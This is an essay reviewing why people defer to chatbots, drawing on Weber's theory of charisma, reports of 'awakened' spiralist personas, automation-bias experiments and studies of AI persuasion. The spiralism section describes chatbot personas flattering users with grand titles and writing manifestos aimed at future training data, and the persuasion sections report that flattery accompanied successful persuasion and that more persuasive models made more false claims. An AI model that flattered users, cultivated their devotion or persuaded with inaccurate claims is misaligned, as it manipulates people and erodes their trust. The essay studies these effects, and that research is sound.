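*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922), the English version of part of *Economy and Society*, distinguishes three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command them. Legal-rational authority rests on rules. A taxpayer obeys a tax inspector because the law gives the inspector's office certain powers, and would obey the inspector's replacement for the same reason. Traditional authority rests on long-standing custom, as with the Azande king whose oracle settled final appeals. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a particular person whom followers regard as exceptionally holy, heroic or gifted. Weber meant these as pure types, and most real authority mixes them.

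For Weber, charisma depends on how followers regard their leader. He did not have to decide whether a prophet really had divine gifts, because the followers' recognition was enough to give the prophet authority. This makes the theory easy to extend to machines. A chatbot doesn't need a personality or an inner life to have charisma in this sense, as long as its users regard it as extraordinary.

Weber thought people turn to such leaders in times of distress, when established institutions seem to have failed them. The leader must then keep proving himself. A war leader must win battles and a prophet must work wonders, or they must at least bring their followers some benefit. If a leader fails for long, his followers desert him. Charismatic authority is therefore unstable, and Weber wrote that "every hour of its existence brings it nearer to this end".

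Charismatic authority can outlast the leader only by turning into something more ordinary. His followers may look for a successor who bears certain signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama, or they may let the leader name one. They may also choose by lot or by oracle, and the successor's legitimacy then depends on the procedure. Eventually the charisma may attach to an office, as it does for Catholics, who accept a priest's sacraments as valid whatever they think of him as a man.

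### How charisma differs from an oracle's authority

People believe a charismatic leader because of who is speaking, whereas on Boyer's account they believe an oracle because nobody in particular seems to be. The two views therefore lead to opposite predictions about which chatbot design will have more authority. Suppose the woman with the letter of resignation could get the same advice from either of two chatbots. One has no name, writes impersonally and has access only to what she has just typed. The other has a name, a warm manner and a stored record of the row she had with her manager in the spring. She should give more weight to the impersonal chatbot's advice if chatbots gain authority as oracles do, and to the other's if they gain it as charismatic leaders do.

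Some psychologists define charisma differently. John Antonakis, whom Zadeh interviewed, treats it as a way of communicating through values, symbols and emotion. He and his colleagues identified twelve tactics, nine of them verbal, such as metaphors, contrasts and rhetorical questions. They trained software to score speeches on their use of these tactics. During the interview, he had an early version of ChatGPT write a speech in the style of Winston Churchill. The speech scored very well, but when he asked for "a charismatic speech", the result was average.

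On Antonakis's definition, a text can be charismatic to a reader who does not know who wrote it, so its charisma would appear in an experiment as a content effect. Charisma in Weber's sense depends on who the reader believes the speaker is, so it would appear as a source effect. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary conversation, because the chatbot's eloquence may convince a user that it is exceptional.

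### Charisma one user at a time

The idea of a charismatic machine is older than today's chatbots. *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’* (Gladden, 2014) used Weber's concept of charisma to examine how people might come to obey a robot. The best-known recent version is *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026), an essay by the religion scholar Morgan Shipley that The Conversation first published in September 2026. Shipley grants that AI has no charisma in the conventional human sense and that most users don't regard their chats as religious, but argues that users can still enter "something resembling a charismatic relationship" with it.

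Shipley attributes this authority to the way a chatbot responds. It replies almost instantly, addresses the user directly, adapts to her circumstances and recalls what she asked before. It also confidently answers questions that have no objectively correct answer, such as what her suffering means. Each exchange gives it more information about her, so its replies seem more and more perceptive, and over time she may come to see it as a uniquely insightful guide rather than a tool. Some scholars call this "generative charisma". A religious leader usually needs a crowd to recognise him collectively, but a chatbot needs no stage, church or disciples and can gain this recognition from one person at a time.

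This process is plausible, but each step also has a more ordinary explanation. A family doctor who remembers a patient's history gives better advice than a stranger, and the patient can trust her more for that reason without thinking her superhuman. Charisma in Weber's sense also requires believing that the source is extraordinary, as some users do seem to. TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* quotes Beth Singler, a scholar of religion and AI, who observes that users often treat chatbots as all-knowing because the chatbots have learned from so much text. Other users treat the chatbot as a master or guru and seek its permission, which researchers call authority projection. Shipley gives no measurement of how many users think this way.

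Shipley's two main examples also seem to involve different sources of authority. GitaGPT, an app whose founder describes it as an "AI spiritual companion", uses avatars of Krishna to give personal guidance drawn from the *Bhagavad Gita*. A Hindu who follows its advice may be deferring to Krishna or to the scripture. The mindfulness teacher Vy Le describes AI as a "channeling" tool that helps people find their inner guru, so the authority she has in mind is the user's own. Shipley connects such practices with what the sociologists Paul Heelas and Linda Woodhead call the "subjective turn", a shift in Western culture towards spirituality based on personal experience. But a person who trusts her own experience above all other authorities is unlikely to become a chatbot's disciple, and may value it because it helps her recognise what she already thinks.

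### Developers' promises

The charisma might belong to the technology as a whole. Morgan Ames developed this idea in *The Charisma Machine* (2019), a study of One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries. Ames calls a technology charismatic when its power comes from the promise of what it will do, regardless of what it does in practice. In Paraguay, she found that many of the laptops broke or lay unused, and that children who did use them mostly preferred games, music and videos to programming. The project's supporters still believed in it. Weber's prophets broke with accepted beliefs, but Ames noticed that charismatic technologies tend to confirm what their admirers already believe. The laptop, for example, appealed to engineers who remembered teaching themselves on computers as boys.

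Chatbots come with even larger promises. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that companies such as OpenAI and Meta want to build "superintelligent" AI, more capable than any human. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) studied how company websites, prominent Silicon Valley figures and the *New York Times* built up excitement about chatbots, and found that this was done partly by presenting language models as models of knowledge. Such claims could lead people to assume that chatbots are more reliable. If the woman with the resignation letter has heard that superintelligence is close, she may credit today's chatbot with some of the powers its developers expect of a later one.

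In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford argue that people often present deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, as magical and beyond scientific explanation, but also as able to detect hidden patterns that reveal who people are and what they will do. The title refers to this combination of mystery and promised accuracy. Sceptics who ask how a system reached its verdict are told that nobody can say, and if they doubt the verdict, they are told how well the system performs. Campolo and Crawford worry that this lets developers enjoy the prestige of a powerful system while avoiding responsibility for what it does. Their argument overlaps with Keane's point about opacity, but adds that people might assume an opaque machine knows something because its makers and admirers keep telling them it does.

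These studies examine what people say about AI, but they don't show that users who hear more of this talk defer more to AI. Ames's concept also fits some audiences better than others. An education minister who orders a million laptops is relying on promises about what they will do, whereas a chatbot user can often test the product herself.

### Spiralism

The clearest candidates for charismatic chatbots are the "awakened" personas that appeared in 2025. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the software engineer Adele Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners had begun to post on behalf of their chatbots. Lopez reports a recurring sequence. A user would announce that her chatbot had "awakened", sometimes after pasting in a prompt meant to produce this effect. She would introduce its persona to others with a long manifesto the chatbot had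 written. Her earlier interests then faded from her posts, and she and the chatbot would start a joint project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or an online community.

The manifestos shared themes such as recursion, consciousness and "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity and growth. Lopez named this loose body of teaching *spiralism*. She found almost nothing like it before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April. The great majority of the cases she saw began with GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. She had no comparison group, but her impression from reading the accounts was that the people most likely to be drawn in used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, brain injury or neurodivergent condition, or were already interested in mysticism. She also stresses that most of the people drawn in were not psychotic.

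Nobody has counted the people involved. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports Lopez's rough estimate that spiralism had reached 10,000 cases across several social media and chat platforms at some point in 2025, but notes that the number is uncertain. Lopez's post puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so 10,000 cases would be about one for every 19,000 users. The true share could be higher, because Lopez could not have found people who kept their awakened chatbots to themselves. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* appears to be a version of the same investigation rather than independent confirmation, since its opening repeats much of Lopez's wording, including the description of the search through Reddit.

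Few people seem to have listened to the spiralists. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), drawing on a report in The Verge, says that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some posts seemed to be written more for future AI models than for human readers, and Lopez likewise found that many manifestos were meant to end up in the training data of the next generation of models. But believers did find each other on Reddit and Discord, and many worked together to spread the message, according to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, which quotes *Rolling Stone*.

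Several details fit Weber's theory well. Users recognised the persona as extraordinary, and many gave up other interests for its cause. Those who became disillusioned most often did so because of what Lopez calls "a lie too blatant", much as a prophet's followers leave when his proofs fail. Users also faced something like a succession problem, and wrote files they called "spores" that described a persona in enough detail to revive it in a new chat or on another company's model. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, many users grieved as though for a friend or lover, and a campaign brought the model back within days. OpenAI retired it again in February 2026. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reports that spiralist posts then fell sharply, but that about half of the accounts Lopez had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject.

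The relationships fit this view less well. Lopez's impression is that they often became romantic, and that "friend" and "brother" were the next most common descriptions. She does not list "master". The chatbot often gave the human a title, such as "Flamebearer", and Lopez thinks the self-importance this encouraged was a large part of why people acted. George's disciples also felt important, because he had chosen them, but they had no doubt that he was in charge.

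A commenter on Lopez's post suggested a simpler explanation, that people who believe a sentient being is trapped and in need may post its messages and demand rights for it out of compassion. They could do this without accepting its judgment on anything else. Lopez replied that most of them did take the teaching at least somewhat seriously and felt hopeful about it. Both could be true, but only her reply supports the charismatic reading. A researcher could test that reading by asking spiralists whether they had let the persona settle questions unrelated to its welfare, such as whether to change jobs.

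### A leader who takes orders

An obvious objection to the comparison is that chatbots do as they are told. A chatbot waits for a message, rewrites its answer when the user dislikes it and apologises when she complains. Weber's charismatic leader, by contrast, believes his followers have a duty to recognise his authority, and he may order them to leave their families or go to war.

The political scientist Cedric Robinson would not have thought this objection defeated the view. As Zadeh explains, Robinson saw the charismatic leader as subordinate to the followers, a projection of their fears and hopes who loses his appeal once he stops carrying out their will. On this theory, leaders seem to read their followers' minds because they reflect what is already there. Gizmodo's *The cult of the chatbot is rising* quotes a spiralist community that described itself in similar terms, as a place for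 people whose chatbot had stopped behaving like a tool and started behaving "like a mirror".

Robinson's version makes it easy to call chatbots charismatic, but charisma then explains less well why users treat them as oracles. A source that only reflects what a person already wants may make her surer of it, and in long conversations this can feed delusional beliefs. It is harder to see how such a source could settle a question she was undecided about, or persuade her to stay in a job she was about to leave.

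A prophet also has a message before he has followers, whereas most chatbots have no cause to promote. The chatbots involved in spiralism may be an exception. Lopez found that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and that some were upset that others had the same "insights", which suggests that the ideas came from the models. She later produced similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 3 4B, whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism spread. But she also found personas that opposed spiralism and seemed only to echo their users. Recurring themes in a model's writing also fall well short of a plan that followers could join.

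The lack of followers is a more serious problem. For Weber, charisma creates a community in which disciples strengthen one another's faith. Shipley answers that a chatbot gains recognition from one person at a time, but then each user lacks this support, and the relationship is closer to a patient's bond with an admired therapist. In some cases the user gathers the followers instead. KQED has reported on self-proclaimed prophets who say they had spiritual awakenings through chatbots. Any charisma in these cases belongs to the prophet, and the chatbot is the source of the revelation.

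### Borrowed authority

Much of what looks like a chatbot's own charisma may come from elsewhere. GitaGPT's authority probably comes from scripture, which is traditional authority in Weber's terms. The chatbot version of the Indian guru Sadhguru, which appears in *Artificial Intelligence Gurus* (Fauria, 2026), probably draws on a living teacher whose followers already revered him. An ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT has no god or guru behind it, but it may benefit from the prestige of science, of the company that made it or of the enormous body of text it learned from. The American commentator Tucker Carlson told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI was "obviously a religion". The University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion?* quotes his reason, that AI gives "a more certain answer than any person can provide", but people could say the same of a laboratory test.

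Researchers could test what a user's deference rests on by observing what happens when she changes chatbots. If it rests on the prestige of science or of AI in general, she should defer about as much to an unfamiliar assistant of similar quality. If it rests on the company's name, she should trust the company's next model as readily as the last. If it rests on charisma, neither should be an adequate replacement for the chatbot she knows. The spiralists who mourned GPT-4o and carried their personas over to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude behaved as the charismatic view predicts, since they stayed loyal to the persona across companies. But many of these users described their relationship as a romance, and people in love also refuse substitutes.

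"Charisma" seems too strong a word for how most users see chatbots. Weber regarded charisma as foreign to everyday routine, whereas people consult chatbots about everyday matters such as dinner, tax forms and difficult emails. Some users may have found chatbots astonishing at first, but Weber's theory implies that this feeling will fade. If they go on accepting the answers afterwards, it may be out of habit.

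## The view that users simply stop checking the machine

People can accept a chatbot's answers out of habit without revering it. Psychologists who study automation have long argued that people save effort where they can and have little reason to keep checking an aid that is usually right. On this view, the woman with the letter of resignation doesn't think her chatbot is extraordinary. It has fixed her spreadsheets and drafted her emails for a year with few problems, and by the time she asks about her job, she has stopped checking what it writes.

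### Errors in a simulated cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer's help in a simulated flight task with people who did not. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

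The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it gave no prompt, so a participant who relied on it would miss the event (an *omission error*). On the other six, it made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and following it was a *commission error*. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one participant followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

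On average, these students guessed that 82% of the aid's recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Someone who expects almost one recommendation in five to be wrong but still follows one that contradicts an accurate gauge has probably not looked at the gauge. Skitka also considered the possibility that people see the gauge and discount it in favour of the computer. A count of errors can't distinguish this deference from inattention.

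Asking people afterwards may not help much either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, ran a similar study with professional pilots, some of whom "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. The researchers' attempt to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who did feel accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

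### Why a reliable aid lowers vigilance

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such errors to divided attention. People become complacent about an automated task when they have manual tasks to do at the same time, because the two compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices. Skitka's students had to make constant corrections with a joystick, and every look at a gauge took their eyes off the target.

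A good record makes checking seem even less worthwhile. A person who checks everything finds a mistake about once in 17 checks if the aid is wrong 6% of the time, but only once in 100 if it is wrong 1% of the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid can still let through fewer errors overall. Suppose people check half the output of an aid that is wrong 10% of the time, and none of the output of an aid that is wrong 1% of the time. They let through errors in 5% of cases with the first aid and 1% with the second.

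A chatbot user usually has no second task to manage, so competition between tasks explains less of her behaviour. Effort may explain more, because she has to open other sources, read them and compare them, while the students could check a prompt with a glance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews studies that looked at checking directly. In one, people with access to AI fact-checked significantly less when they answered medical questions, and did worse. In another, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they received, even on hard tasks where the tool's accuracy was low.

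### Algorithm appreciation

People may also start out trusting machine advice more than human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The estimate was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the label. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of hit songs and romantic attraction. In all three tasks, participants had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake.

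People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still use it too little, so this preference is not the same as automation bias. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice was an average of 314 people's guesses and deserved almost full weight. Participants moved only 34% of the way towards it, though they gave it more weight than another person's guess. Expertise made this underuse worse. When 70 national security professionals made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source and were less accurate than members of the public who had received the same algorithmic advice.

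In these experiments, participants gave a numerical estimate before they saw the advice. Most chatbot users ask first and may never form their own estimate to weigh against the answer.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them decide when to consult a chatbot. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

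In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 had GPT-4o on the page as an optional aid. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly reduce their confidence.

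Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person delegates part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted submitting that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Over three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

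The 73% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are tempted to choose anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake without help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Submitting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone didn't think about it, since they may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

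### When using the aid stops paying

The figures from the first experiment also show how often a chatbot can be wrong before people would do better without it. Let *e* be the share of puzzles on which it is wrong. If people go on using it in the same way whatever its error rate, their accuracy in per cent will be

71.0 × (1 − e) + 31.5 × e

This equals the unaided 45.8% when

e = (71.0 − 45.8) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 25.2 / 39.5 ≈ 0.64

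So access to the chatbot would do more harm than good only if it were wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. If it were wrong on half of them, people with the chatbot would solve about 51%, still more than people working alone.

The threshold is so high because people are bad at these puzzles. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They solved 64.2% without the chatbot, 81.0% when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, so it would stop helping them overall once it was wrong about 47% of the time. The threshold was lower for Skitka's students, who could read a gauge perfectly well. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost them about 6 on the 12 it did not, so it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events. It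 failed on 12%, and the students who had it gave 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for those without it.

Failing to check therefore does the most harm where people would have done well alone. The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight, but a pilot who misses an engine fire can't make up for it by responding promptly to ten routine events. Still, in many everyday tasks, someone who rarely checks a good chatbot will benefit overall. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be a sensible policy. It becomes a bias when people fail to check more carefully when errors are more likely or would do more harm.

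### Money and time pressure

If people skip checks to save effort, paying them for accuracy should make them check more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, money and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Participants also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

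Time pressure made little difference to how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and others had unlimited time. After consulting the chatbot, the hurried participants followed 72% of its wrong answers, and those with unlimited time followed 75%. The hurried participants solved fewer puzzles overall.

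Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the money alone, in experiments that also let participants decline to answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI model would nearly always get them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%.

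In the third experiment, AI advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Among people with access to the AI, these stakes reduced its use only slightly, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions, and raised the share of correct answers to 17%. In the fourth experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question. Those with AI declined 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%.

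Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They had probably found chatbots reliable on other questions, and the researchers' own checks found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently answered most of the film questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Participants who had access to AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74. Anyone who is 74% sure should accept a bet that wins or loses ten cents. They overestimated the AI on this kind of question, and more effort would not have corrected that unless they could remember the film.

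These film questions come closer to oracular authority than the puzzles do. People who had forgotten the colour of a uniform couldn't work it out, as they could the cost of the ball, but they accepted the AI's answer anyway. The experiments had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine, so they can't show whether people stopped saying "I don't know" because the answer came from an AI or because they were given an answer at all.

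### Doctors, radiologists and cadets

Professionals have more knowledge to check a chatbot's answers against, and more reason to use it. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

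Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the whole gap came from those cases, the loss on each would be about 28 points. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial has no unaided score. Without one, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, and a threshold can't be calculated. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, in which cues about the AI's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

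An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The ten correct suggestions may have made the radiologists less vigilant, but no group saw errors from the start, so they may also have made no difference.

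At the other extreme, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion in only 38 of 560 assessments of tissue images (about 7%). Time pressure made these errors more severe but no more frequent. The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, as had the participants in the algorithm appreciation experiments.

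The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar division in earlier research. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts performed tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that many of the online workers had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That may be true, but it does not explain well why radiologists misread mammograms.

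Training might help in some settings. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches its students about AI and high-stakes decisions, but it also selects them, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible. The Pakistani physicians had also taken an AI course, but the planted errors still misled them.

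### What inattention cannot explain

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI assistant were substantially more persuasive than bare hints that gave the assistant's answer without any argument. If people had simply stopped checking, the answer alone would have been enough. Participants were evidently responding to something in what the assistant wrote, perhaps its reasoning or its manner. Flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion.

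Their experiments also complicate the idea that users become less vigilant with use. Participants discussed five questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Their reliance on it was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. When nobody told them the correct answers, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Participants may already have become less vigilant over months of using chatbots, but an experiment with five conversations can't show that.

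All the tasks in these experiments had right answers, but the woman's question about whether to leave her job does not. Automation bias can explain part of what happened to her. The chatbot told her that her savings would last seven months, and she could have checked this by dividing her savings by her monthly spending. If it failed to mention that she would lose her employer's pension contributions, she might not have thought of them, which would be an omission error. But she had no gauge to check on whether she ought to leave, so failing to check one can't be why she accepted the chatbot's verdict.

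Following advice is also different from holding a belief. Shaw and Nave's participants submitted an answer and moved on to the next puzzle, and the researchers describe their results as a snapshot. None of these experiments asked people weeks later whether they still believed what the AI had told them. Someone who adopts an answer without thinking about it may believe it firmly afterwards or may soon forget it.

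Inattention also doesn't explain why someone would ask a machine what her suffering means or whether she has wronged a friend, since it begins only once there is an answer to accept. Saving effort may explain some of these requests. The tarot practitioners who asked an AI which meaning of the cards was right wanted to avoid working through the ambiguity themselves. But the DeepSeek users who exchanged corrections to their *Bazi* prompts and compared the readings with their own lives detail by detail put in a good deal of effort. Many of them paid close attention to what the chatbot told them and still believed it.

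## The view that users are moved by good arguments and a good record

People who read a chatbot's reply closely may believe it because it gives good reasons. The woman with the letter of resignation learned from her chatbot how long her savings would last and why she should wait for her March bonus. If an accountant friend had told her the same things, nobody would compare the friend to an oracle. She also had a year of mostly good experience with the chatbot. On this view, most belief change after talking to AI is ordinary learning from arguments and a source's record.

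### Arguing with conspiracy believers

The best-known evidence comes from believers in conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists had thought almost impossible to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The 2,190 believers rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. For most of them, the model was instructed to argue against the theory and answer the person's own reasons for believing it. In the control group, it chatted about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

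In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21% among people whose theory the model disputed and by 1% in the control group. More than a quarter of the first group no longer thought their theory more likely true than false. In the second, belief fell by 19%. Two months later, belief in the first group had not significantly recovered. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and one as misleading. The model did not significantly reduce belief among the 1.2% of participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, but this group was too small for a precise estimate.

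*Just the facts* reports a later experiment that looked for the cause of the effect, using eight versions of the dialogue and 1,297 participants. The effect survived when the researchers warned participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate the AI, and when the model kept its answers short or offered information without trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. These participants were still talking to the same AI, so some of the effect should have remained if the AI's standing alone had been changing minds. The effect was also larger among people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. If inattention explained the effect, it should have been smaller among these people.

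The method also works on newer theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attack was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Five rounds of dialogue reduced such beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations relative to a control group, some of whom had read a fact sheet about the attack. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the approach to much older ideas.

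### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. One told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, and one told to make moral appeals moved them by less than 8.3.

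Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had done their final training. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Model size also mattered, but later training produced a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, more than the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

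Rand, Pennycook and others found a similar pattern among voters in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). As Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris two months before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while those that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In tests on 3,648 people in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

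*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with professional canvassers, members of the public and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, over 18,978 conversations. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than that. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than the debaters, whom the researchers had by then coached on how the AI argued. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. It can't owe much to the prestige of AI, because the researchers did not tell participants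 whether they were talking to a machine, though some may have guessed.

Facts are not the only thing that persuades people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed some Americans a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students who had excelled at school but couldn't afford college. Other participants discussed the same policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to build rapport and show compassion and typically wrote only 258 words per conversation. The video and the chatbot were about equally persuasive. In a second experiment, ordinary campaign advertisements were as persuasive as a newer model, or slightly more so.

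Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. One possible reason is that their conversations averaged seven turns, which leaves room for many more claims than 200 words do.

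### Persuasion with false claims

If people learn from good arguments, true claims should persuade them more than false ones. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker that the researchers had validated against professionals rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

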